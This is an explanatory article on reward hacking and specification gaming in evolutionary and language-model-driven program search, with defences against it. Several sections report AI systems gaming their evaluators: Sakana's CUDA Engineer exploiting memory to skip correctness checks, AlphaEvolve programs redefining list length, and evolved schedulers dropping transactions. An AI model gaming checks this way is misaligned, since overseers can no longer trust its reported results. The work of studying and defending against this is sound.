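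The textbook solution, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, is for the robot to turn towards whichever side has the stronger light, so that it weaves towards the lamp. In many of the evolved populations, the robot instead kept turning in one direction and tightened or loosened the curve according to its sensors, which moved it towards the light in a series of loops. Other robots reversed in small arcs to correct their heading, and some occasionally drove to the lamp backwards.

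Lehman and colleagues later wrote that the spinning solutions occupy an "extremely large" part of the search space, while the textbook solution occupies a tiny part because it requires a delicate balance between two turns. The original paper gives this only as one possible reason why looping won.

The controller was simple enough for a rough check. It had one input, 1 if the left sensor was brighter and 0 otherwise, and four weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7, giving 65,536 combinations. If we ignore the limits of the motors and classify each combination by which wheel turns faster, about 70 per cent turn the robot the same way whatever the input, and about 10 per cent turn it left when the left sensor is brighter and right otherwise. Many combinations in both groups would never get the robot to the lamp, so these percentages aren't shares of working solutions, but they are some evidence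 that looping solutions are more common.

Looping may also have won because it worked better. By the end, the evolved robots reached the lamp more often, averaged over six runs, than robots with the best hand-tuned version of Braitenberg's design, though the team's statistical test gave a probability of 0.935, just short of the customary 0.95. Watson and colleagues suggest that this was because the robots read their sensors infrequently. A fast swaggering robot overshot before it could correct its course, so the team had to run it below top speed, while looping robots used higher speeds. Selection would then have favoured looping even if it had been no more common, and the two explanations are hard to separate in this experiment. Looping was a valid solution in either case, because the goal was to reach the light.

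### When optimising a proxy remains safe

A measure is safe at any strength of selection if it ranks every candidate as the goal does, or if its errors have a known limit. Suppose the measure is never wrong by more than *b*. The top scorer may be overrated by up to *b*, and the best candidate in the population may be underrated by up to *b*, so the top scorer's true value is within 2*b* of the best, however many candidates there are. It is hard to show that the limit also holds for unfamiliar candidates, which the search may well end up selecting.

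Without such a limit, the designer can keep to the region where the measure has proved reliable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. By this standard, a proxy can have errors and still be useful. An engineer who already has a working gait for the walking robot could apply the same standard by testing on a real floor whether the evolved gait is any better.

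The designer can also search less. In the normal model with σ² = 1, cutting the number of random candidates from 1,000 to 100 reduces the winner's expected true value from about 2.3 to 1.8. If 1 candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, the same cut reduces the chance that the search includes one from about 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Whether the smaller search is better depends on how much harm an exploit would do.

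Lehman mentions algorithms that satisfice, meaning they accept a good enough result instead of looking for the highest score. How well this protects against exploits depends on the threshold the designer sets. Suppose again that 1 random candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that passes any threshold. If 1 in 100 is a legitimate solution that passes, the first candidate to pass has about a 1 per cent chance of being an exploit. If the designer raises the threshold until only 1 in a million is a legitimate solution that passes, that chance rises to about 99 per cent.

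## Errors in simulators, games and hardware

A well-chosen fitness function can still reward the wrong candidates if the simulator that runs them has a fault. In *f(B(g))*, the error is in *B(g)*, the behaviour that the evaluator computes, while *f* scores that behaviour correctly. Lehman and colleagues call such cases unintended debugging, because the search exposes unknown faults.

### Swimmers that gained free energy

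A physics simulator divides time into short steps and works out each new position and speed from the previous ones. Karl Sims's simulator at first used the simplest way to do this, Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. According to Lehman and colleagues, this worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up in faster motion. Creatures evolved that twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly and moved through water at impossible speeds.

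A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Without friction, a real weight swings with constant energy. Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + (*h*ω)² at each step, where *h* is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With a step of a thousandth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy every second, which a little drag from the water would absorb. If it swings ten times a second, the gain per step is a hundred times larger, and the energy grows about fiftyfold every second.

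These numbers aren't Sims's, but they show why fast twitching helped a creature swim. The simulated water resisted any moving surface, so a body part that moved faster than its muscles could drive it also pushed the creature along faster. Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the time step. His jumping creatures relied on a different fault, in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air if two corners of its body touched in a certain way.

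### Soft robots that made their own simulation less accurate

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells. Short time steps make a simulation accurate but slow, so their simulator set each robot's step length by a rule of thumb. Robots with few cells got long steps, on the assumption that robots with more cells were less stable and needed shorter ones.

The search found robots with only a few cells, which moved over the ground as follows:

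1. The small body led the simulator to choose a long time step.
2. During one such step, the lowest cells moved from above the ground to below it, and the simulator didn't detect the collision in between.
3. At the next step the simulator found cells inside the ground and applied an upward force to push them out.
4. The push gave the robot energy that it hadn't had before, so it bounced, sank in again and got another push.

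The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. A real floor resists a foot from the moment of contact, so the foot loses energy on the way down and gets back at most what it lost. The simulator let the robots' cells sink into the ground without resistance but still pushed them out, so they gained energy. If the push grows with depth, as a spring's does, the energy grows with the square of the depth. A time step ten times as long would then let a cell sink about ten times as far and give it about a hundred times the energy.

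In this case the genotype affected the accuracy of its own evaluation. The least accurately simulated robots gained the most energy, so selection favoured them. Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

### An aircraft brake with no recorded force

In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design control software for the brake that stops aircraft when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable that runs to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted the aircraft to stop quickly but smoothly, without too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot.

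He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. This made him suspicious, so he looked for a bug. He found none in the evolutionary algorithm, but he did find one in the simulator's calculation of the force at the moment the hook caught the cable. Some of the evolved programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, as a counter with a maximum of 65,535 does when it reaches 65,536. The scoring rule treated zero force as no stress and gave a perfect score to braking that would have wrecked the aircraft.

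Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow. But in the usual floating-point format, a number that is too large becomes infinity, and rolling over to zero is typical of integers, so their account probably omits some detail of the mechanism. They report that the experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software. His papers later counted as early work in search-based software engineering, where engineers use such searches to find bugs on purpose.

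### Faults in models, games and opponents

The carbon model that let atoms occupy the same position had the same kind of weakness. The physicists had presumably tested it on arrangements that real atoms can form, but the search could try others.

Evolution has also found bugs in commercial games, which have had far more testing than most research simulators. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved neural networks to play Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One network lured an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. The game awarded points for the enemy but didn't deduct a life, so the network could repeat the trick until the trial ended. Another network completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves that stopped the game from advancing. The platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly, which raised the best known score from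 around 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, but even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the second bug.

An evaluation can also go wrong because of a flaw in an opponent. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored board to fit the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A program that stores the full grid needs a trillion cells to fit a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically.

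These cases are hard to prevent by ordinary testing because people test a simulator or a game on the inputs they expect, such as a creature that moves at a reasonable speed or a player who tries to reach the next level. An evolutionary search is not limited to such inputs, and selection multiplies any candidate whose score is raised by a fault. Sims came to believe that his creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding.

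### A circuit that depended on its chip

Testing candidates on real hardware is one way to avoid simulator errors. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved an electronic circuit and tested every candidate on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose components software can rewire. The search used a corner of the chip with 100 cells, and the genotype was the 1,800 bits that configured them.

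The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson allowed neither a clock nor external timing components, which an engineer would normally use, and each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. The equipment played ten half-second tones to each candidate in random order and measured the average output voltage for each tone. The score was the difference between the averages for the two frequencies. With 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

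The measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones when a circuit merely copied its input to its output. The correction that Thompson applied suggests the difference was about 0.7 per cent. Without it, these useless circuits scored slightly above zero, and the search could not progress beyond them.

By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task without visible errors. Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered, and only 32 of the 100 did. Some of the 32 had no connections that could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later attempts to reproduce the circuit in simulation or build it from separate chips failed.

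Thompson reports that the circuit worked perfectly over a 10 °C range, the same range the chip had gone through during evolution. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a cool evening, the output was wrong a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory.

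The circuit depended only partly on the particular silicon it evolved on. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score. But another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on other chips of the same type.

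### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based only on the quality of the oscillation could not guide the search at first. Layzell therefore also rewarded circuits for stronger output, even if it was only noise.

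Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But on an oscilloscope, some high-scoring circuits turned out not to oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the tracks of the printed circuit board serving as an aerial. The test lasted only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

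Two errors combined here. The reward for strength, a hint of the kind designers add to get a search started, favoured amplifiers. Nobody had thought of the laboratory as part of the evaluator, but it supplied a signal to amplify.

Other circuits relied on different equipment in the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to earth. Some stopped oscillating when a colleague unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading such a circuit made it work again with the iron on or off, but only if the switches on the board closed in the original order. Testing on real hardware removes the gap between simulated and real physics, but it also allows circuits to depend on their surroundings.

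### Exploits or solutions?

The fast swimmers are exploits, because Sims wanted ways of swimming that obey physics, and the aircraft brake is an exploit too. Thompson's circuit is harder to call an exploit. He wanted to show that evolution could use physical properties of silicon that engineers normally avoid, and the circuit did so while performing its task. A manufacturer who wanted to mass-produce the circuit would judge it a failure, because it would have to work on chips that the search never tested.

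Bird and Layzell treat the radio as a discovery. They argue that evolution can't invent a new kind of sensor in a simulation, because the programmer decides in advance what a sensor can respond to. The radio was a new kind of sensor that nobody had specified. They compare circuits that depend on a particular laboratory to organisms specialised for an environment that hardly changes. Constraining the search would make its circuits easier to understand, but would also rule out such inventions. This is a good argument about how sensors evolve, but the radio still isn't an oscillator, and anybody who needed a 25 kHz signal would have to reject it.

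A candidate that relies on a feature of its test environment can be useful if that feature will also be present when somebody uses it. Real water supplies no free energy, and the radio won't have the same computers nearby outside the laboratory. One solution evolved by Babak Hodjat's team does meet this condition. It was a set of rules for a multiplexer, a device that forwards one of several inputs, and it seemed to have too few rules to be possible. The team expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution was correct on every possible input. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, which is harmless as long as the same software runs it.

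The Q\*bert bug would also pass, since it should work on any copy of that version of the game. The network found the best known way to get a high score, but if the goal was a program that learns to play the game as people do, its million points are very little evidence of success.

### The reality gap

Robots are used in the physical world, but most evolutionary work on them starts in simulation. The drop in performance when a controller moves from the simulator to the physical robot is called the reality gap.

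Simulated and real performance can differ even when the simulator has no bugs. Every simulator simplifies friction, motors and sensors, so some gaits work better in simulation than in reality, and the search tends to pick those. If gait A covers 2 metres in simulation but only 0.4 metres on a real floor, while gait B covers 1.4 metres in simulation and 1.3 metres on the floor, the search will choose A.

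More accurate simulators reduce the problem, but in 2019 Lehman still described both building them and transferring controllers to reality as challenging areas of research. He also warned that a controller could perform well in its first real trials and fail later, either because the simulator left out rare but dangerous situations or because conditions changed after the robot entered service.

### Noise on unreliable features

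Another approach is to keep the search from relying on the simulator's errors. Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tried this at the University of Sussex in 1995, when they evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles or find a light. They ran the search with different amounts of random noise in the simulation and then tested the evolved controllers on the real robot. Simulated and real behaviour matched very well when the simulation had about as much noise as the real robot, and less well with other amounts.

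Jakobi then developed this into a method for building deliberately simple simulators. The designer lists the features of the world that the task requires, such as the response of a robot's sensors to a nearby wall. The simulator models these reasonably well, with some variation. Everything else in the simulator varies at random from one trial to the next, so a controller that depends on it will do well in some trials and badly in others. Selection then favours controllers that use only the reliable features.

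For the walking robot, the engineer could randomly vary the floor's friction between trials, so that a gait that works only at one exact value would usually fail. Thompson similarly proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He wasn't certain it would succeed, because ten chips can't cover every combination of conditions.

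Noise protects only against errors in the parts of a simulation that the designer thinks to vary. Random friction would not have removed the free energy in Sims's water, because Euler's method adds energy whatever the friction is. Randomising the time step might have exposed the error that Cheney's robots exploited, but only someone who already suspected the time step would have thought to randomise it.

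Researchers in reinforcement learning later adopted much the same idea under the name domain randomisation. It is now a standard way to train controllers for walking robots in simulation before moving them to hardware. The success of these controllers suggests that noise can work on machines far more complicated than Jakobi's, but most of them were not evolved, so they are only indirect evidence about controllers that are.

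### Selecting for transferability

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux argued that the best solutions in simulation often get their scores from effects that the simulator models badly, so a high score and good transfer to reality conflict. Their transferability approach, which they set out in full in 2013, makes transfer a second objective alongside the ordinary score.

Testing every candidate on the robot would defeat the purpose of simulating, so the method tests very few. Occasionally during the search, it runs one candidate on the robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. It uses these measurements to build a statistical model that predicts the difference for untested candidates, assuming that similar behaviours transfer about equally well. The search then selects for both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference. In the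 example above, one trial of gait A would reveal a large difference, the model would predict large differences for similar gaits, and the search would favour B.

Koos and his colleagues tested the method on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and on a four-legged robot with eight motors that had to walk. In both cases it found efficient controllers that transferred well, with only about ten trials on the physical robot, compared with thousands of evaluations in the simulator.

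The engineer doesn't have to know what is wrong with the simulator to test candidates on a real robot, which is the main advantage of this method over adding noise. If a twitching gait gained free energy in simulation, a trial on the robot would show that it performed worse there, even if nobody knew that Euler's method caused the error. The method requires a physical robot that can run the candidates, so it couldn't have helped Sims, whose creatures existed only in simulation.

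Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) also combined a large search in simulation with a few physical tests, but they made the final choice during the tests. Their search collected many different gaits for a six-legged robot. When the robot was damaged, it tried some of them on the real floor and settled on one that still worked. Lehman and colleagues report that this took less than two minutes. The simulator didn't have to rank the gaits correctly, as long as at least one of them worked on the damaged robot.

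Neither kind of physical test makes a simulator safe in general. The 2026 proof about imperfect world models implies that, over a large enough set of controllers, almost any inaccurate simulator ranks some pair of them in the wrong order. The transferability approach predicts the difference between simulation and reality from about ten trials, and the search may move to behaviours for which that prediction is wrong. The trials also cover only the conditions in which the engineer runs them, so a gait that works on a dry laboratory floor may slip on a wet one.

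## Tests and scoring code as the fitness function

In genetic programming, the candidates are pieces of code, and fitness is often the number of tests a candidate passes. A robot evolved in simulation may fail on a real floor, but an evaluator can run an evolved program on real inputs and check the output. The tests are the weak point, because programmers write them to catch the mistakes that other programmers make, and a search can produce code that no programmer would write.

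### Repairs that got round the tests

GenProg repairs faulty software. The user supplies the program and a set of tests that a correct version should pass. GenProg deletes, copies and moves statements at random, runs the tests on each variant, and lets variants that pass more tests leave more offspring. Lehman and colleagues report that it often succeeds, but they also collected three cases in which it passed the tests without correctly repairing the program.

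MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the numbers from the input, so a program that always returned the single number 7 would also have passed. A complete test must also check that the output is a rearrangement of the input.

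Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the target was missing. Every program shared the same target files, so the deletion gave the rest of the population perfect scores too. The scoring was valid only if candidates couldn't alter those files.

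In the third case, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, so that no candidate would compute forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. The researchers had assumed that a program that doesn't finish must be busy. A limit on elapsed time would have caught the sleeping programs. Lehman and colleagues report that in all these projects, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs.

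### Why a passing patch is often wrong

Other researchers later examined the patches that GenProg and two similar systems had produced. According to *ARJA* (2017), a paper on repairing Java programs, these researchers found that most were incorrect and amounted to deleting a single piece of functionality. They then built Kali, which can only delete functionality. On GenProg's benchmark, Kali found at least as many patches that passed the tests as the three earlier systems.

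Suppose a program crashes on images with a damaged colour table, and one test checks that it no longer does. Deleting the code that reads colour tables will make the program pass that test. The program will also pass all the other tests if none of them uses an image with a colour table.

The Kali researchers also found that correct patches are rare among the possible edits, while patches that merely pass the tests are relatively common, so a search will probably find a wrong patch first. Adding tests to fix this has had mixed results. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes two ways of generating extra tests automatically, which the researchers tried on 224 bugs. The new tests could change the resulting patch but weren't effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. One general difficulty is that a generated input comes without the correct output, and the only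 program available to compute it is the faulty one.

Filtering out bad patches has had more success. *Astor* (2018) reports that one framework, which runs patched programs on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, rejected 321 of 427 incorrect patches that had passed the original tests, but let the other 106 through. Another method blocked 56.3 per cent of incorrect patches without blocking any correct ones.

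### A language model as the source of mutations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar loop but replaces random edits with a language model. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies a simple starting program, a description of the problem and an evaluator. Each round then goes as follows:

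1. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and puts them in a prompt, along with the user's description and advice.
2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program within a fixed time and gives it one or more scores.
4. High-scoring programs join the pool that supplies later prompts.

The system rediscovered the best known solution to most of the problems and improved on it in several.

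To find a mathematical object such as a dense packing, AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that searched for the object rather than programs that built it directly. The evaluator gave each program perhaps 100 seconds and scored the best object it found, so one call to the language model could lead to millions of trials. If 1,000 programs each try a million objects, the search compares a billion objects using the same score. AlphaEvolve therefore doesn't necessarily put less optimisation pressure on the evaluator than its predecessor FunSearch, even though it needs only thousands of language model samples where FunSearch used millions.

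A language model also changes which mutations are likely. Random edits rarely produce a change that needs ten new lines at once, because most of those lines are useless or harmful without the others. A model trained on code can write all ten in one step, whether they implement a better algorithm or an exploit.

The model also receives the user's description of the problem, so its edits may meet a requirement that the evaluator doesn't check, which random edits could do only by luck. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve only the hint that a construction of a certain size was possible, and it immediately found much better constructions than it had without the hint. But a prompt can also include how the scoring works, and the large amount of code in the model's training data shows many ways for scoring code to fail.

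This brings program evolution closer to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, which requires an agent with goals of its own. The published cases don't settle whether the model is such an agent. It might propose a trick because the trick will fool the evaluator, or it might write an odd program for some other reason and selection might keep it. The designer has to repair the evaluator either way, but a model that deliberately looked for flaws would probably find the next one much sooner.

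### How recent evaluators failed

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. It describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One participant reported that a program had defined its own type of list and changed what the list's length meant.

This trick works even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator. The evolved programs are in Python, where the standard length function runs code defined by the list's type. A program can therefore return a list of three items for which the function gives a length of a million, and an evaluator that rewards long lists will score it highly. The study doesn't describe a fix. One solution would be to run the candidate separately, have it write its answer as plain text, and let the evaluator count the items itself.

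Georgiev and colleagues describe loopholes in evaluators that had to enforce a condition everywhere but checked it only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, although it is negative everywhere else. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. It is safer to accept only functions that can't be negative, such as squares. Other loopholes arose because evaluators depended on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

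*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that counted a missing response as a success. The team was building filters to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To test the filters, it used AlphaEvolve to improve an automatic method of disguising such requests. Early runs sometimes produced requests so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator scored these as successes. The team changed the metric to count a missing response as a failure.

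Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer combined language models with evolution to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Its evaluator had to measure a kernel's speed and check that its answer was correct. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, reported both the company's claim of kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones and an outside user's finding that some of them were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that such a system can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". According to the company, its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

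Memory exploits are possible because an evaluator often computes the right answer itself for comparison. If that answer is still in memory when the kernel runs, a kernel that only returns the contents of that memory may pass, and it will be extremely fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for generated kernels, describes another trick, in which the model calls existing high-level operations instead of writing a kernel. The update made the tests more robust and added a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed is plausible. Simple arithmetic can sometimes expose a false claim. For example, if a kernel has to read 8 gigabytes and the processor can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, no correct kernel can finish in less than 4 milliseconds.

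*Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* also reports cases in which its system, which rewrites its own code to do better on programming tests, raised a score without solving the underlying problem.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully documented recent case. The task was to schedule database transactions to finish as early as possible. Each program received three workloads of 100 transactions and scored 1,000,000/(1 + *m*), where *m* was the total time its schedules took. The best program that scheduled every transaction had an *m* of 227 and scored 4,386. Another program had an *m* of 46 and scored 21,277, because it scheduled one transaction from each workload and dropped the other 297.

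The evaluator checked that a schedule was valid by testing whether it was a rearrangement of the transactions it contained, which is true of any list without repeats. It never tested whether the schedule contained all the required transactions. GenProg's sorting test had nearly the same omission. The empty list, the deleted target files and the crashed servers also got high scores for missing output, because an evaluator that looks only for errors will find none in work that a program hasn't done.

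### Exact verifiers

The most reliable defence is an evaluator that checks every condition of the problem exactly. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) evolved programs that place a given number of circles in a square to maximise the sum of their radii. His verifier shares no code with the evolved programs. It checks with zero tolerance that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, then adds up the radii itself.

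Even a small tolerance would matter. If a verifier accepts overlaps of up to 0.000001, each radius can grow by half that amount, which adds 0.00005 to the sum of the radii for 100 circles. This could be enough to beat a record that people have refined to six decimal places.

Sander's programs beat the circle-packing records for ten circle counts between 101 and 114, by 2.4 to 5.4 per cent, and the website that keeps the records accepted the results. But his table shows that the starting program had already beaten all ten records before any evolution. Across his 12 test cases, the records total about 57.39, the starting program's results 59.39 and the final results 59.98, so more than three quarters of the gain came from the starting program. The verifier can confirm that the packings are valid, but not that evolution was responsible for them.

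Exact checks are harder when a result has to hold in infinitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in number systems based on prime numbers. The evaluator could test a construction on many primes but not all. In three dimensions, a second AI system derived a proof for one construction and a third translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for this, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

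### Held-out tests

Many tasks have no exact verifier. For these, the usual defence is to test the winner on data not used in the search. Kramár and colleagues did this when they used AlphaEvolve to design filters called probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search tried about 2,500 designs and closed about half of the gap in test error between an ordinary probe and the best possible one. The test results improved less than the scores during the search did.

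The team attributed this partly to luck. A probe's quality depends on the random numbers its training starts from, and the search kept designs that had got good ones. The team reduced this effect by training each design several times. The test data also differed from the search data on purpose, because the filter would have to handle unfamiliar requests.

On the held-out data, the final evolved probe did better overall than an ordinary probe of the type the search started from, with a weighted test error of 2.53 per cent against 3.53. It also caught far more of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. But the search score didn't include requests disguised by known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The evolved probe missed 11.28 per cent of these, while the ordinary probe missed 2.40 per cent.

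Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, finding out why the held-out results lag behind the score, and fixing the set-up before running a larger search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also uses held-out tests to study the problem, with a set of real tasks that only the researchers can use to evaluate the code. Held-out tests give less protection with repeated use, however, because each time a designer changes the set-up in response to the results, those results become part of the selection.

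New data also doesn't help if the same faulty code scores it. A thousand new workloads wouldn't have exposed the program that dropped 297 transactions, because it would have dropped nearly all of their transactions too, and the evaluator would have accepted the schedules.

### Running the winners again

That problem requires a separate check of what the winning program did. In a follow-up paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues reran winning programs and checked directly whether they had done the whole job. To save time, they reran a program only if it would beat the best valid program so far, which meant rerunning about six programs per search run instead of two hundred. Each of the five tasks had 120 winners, one from each search run, although seven winners on one task couldn't be rerun.

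| Task | What the scorer accepted | Winners that did this | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | Schedules with transactions missing | 3 of 120 | Running the program again and counting |
| Sending data between cloud regions | Plans that sent no data | 2 of 113 | Running the program again and checking delivery |
| Sending data between cloud regions | Plans that misstated their price | 2 of 113 | Comparing the plan with the real network |
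| Serving language models | Servers that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | The success rate in the original logs |
| Packing circles; spreading points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 on each task | The evaluator's own checks |

The second run didn't reveal the misstated prices either, because a second evaluation isn't an independent check on anything it reuses from the first. The simulator calculated a plan's cost from network prices that the plan itself supplied, so running it again gave the same false total. The researchers found the error only by comparing those prices with the real ones.

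The follow-up also shows how widely an exploit can spread within a run. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the exploit, as did over a third of all candidates.

### A critique agent before the run

The defences so far examine a program after the search has produced it. An AlphaEvolve experiment can take several days and thousands of calls to a language model, so it's worth looking for flaws before it starts. The interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied included a critique agent, a language model that reviewed each new experiment before it ran. Its prompt listed common patterns that lead to reward hacking, which the AlphaEvolve team had collected. Users could also try the evaluator on a few programs first.

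Participants found the agent helpful, and the researchers judged it effective at spotting common hacks. But hacks still commonly emerged during the runs, as one would expect when the reviewer works from a list of known patterns. One mathematician said that runs that seemed to be going well were often cheating. The study doesn't measure how many flaws the agent caught or missed, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence for such tools is limited.

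The mathematicians relied heavily on pictures of the constructions the programs produced and on the shape of the score curve. They rarely read the code, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They often started with short runs, fixed what went wrong and then launched longer ones.

### What a reported gain establishes

Even an accurate score can give a misleading picture of a search method. *Evolution or Illusion?* compares three methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each. The ranking of the methods changed with the number of runs, and researchers usually report only one to three. In the task of sending data between cloud regions, the method EvoX came last when the comparison used one run and first when it used the best of 40.

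More runs also give the search more chances to find an exploit. Two of the 40 runs with another method, AdaEvolve, found the trick of scheduling one transaction per workload. At that rate, a single run would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and three runs about 15 per cent. Oved and colleagues count this in favour of using many runs, because it exposed a flaw that others using the benchmark had missed. This is a good argument if somebody looks at the winning program.

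The exploit also distorts the comparison between single runs. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 over its 40 runs, ahead of 4,255 and 4,229 for the other two methods. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last. EvoX's rise to first place on the cloud task is also doubtful, because the follow-up found that its top program had misstated its price. Exploits don't explain all the changes in ranking, though, since a smaller reversal occurred on the task of spreading points in a triangle, where the evaluator checks the output properly.

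To claim that evolution works, researchers also have to compare it with a simpler method, such as asking the language model for a fresh program each time, with no earlier programs in the prompt, and keeping the best. Such comparisons usually give both methods the same number of programs. But evolutionary prompts contain earlier code, which makes them longer. Oved and colleagues found that producing one evolved program used about six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as producing a fresh one.

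They therefore removed the exploits and repeated the comparison at equal cost. AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold advantage in transaction scheduling fell to 2 per cent. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, evolution was at most 5 per cent ahead, and in one of those it was slightly behind. In the other three, all on the triangle task, it was ahead by 23 to 28 per cent. These margins may understate evolution's advantage, because it was still improving when the comparison ended, while fresh sampling had nearly stopped improving.

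The results also depend on the language model. In the main experiments, which used GPT-5 mini, evolution's average advantage at equal cost was about 2 per cent on the three computer-systems tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 30 per cent on the same tasks.

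## Selection pressures that the fitness function does not state

Even when every candidate is scored correctly, the designer doesn't fully control what the search selects for. The program copies high scorers with random changes, so a candidate whose children mostly fail leaves few descendants, even if its own score is high. Selection therefore also favours candidates whose children still work after these changes, which the fitness function doesn't measure.

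### Effective fitness

Suppose organisms of type A make ten copies of themselves per generation, but mutations ruin half of them. Type B makes only six copies, of which 95 per cent are intact. A leaves 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 working offspring and B leaves 6 × 0.95 = 5.7. If the two types start in equal numbers, B makes up 99 per cent of the working population after 35 generations. A score for copying speed would have put A far ahead. (The sum ignores the rare mutations that repair a damaged copy.)

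The figures 5.0 and 5.7 are the effective fitness of the two types, which is copying speed times the share of viable offspring. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) uses the same product as a strain's growth rate. Because the share of viable offspring depends on the mutation rate, so does which type wins. If mutations were half as frequent, about 71 per cent of A's copies and 97 per cent of B's would be intact, and A would win with an effective fitness of 7.1 against B's 5.8.

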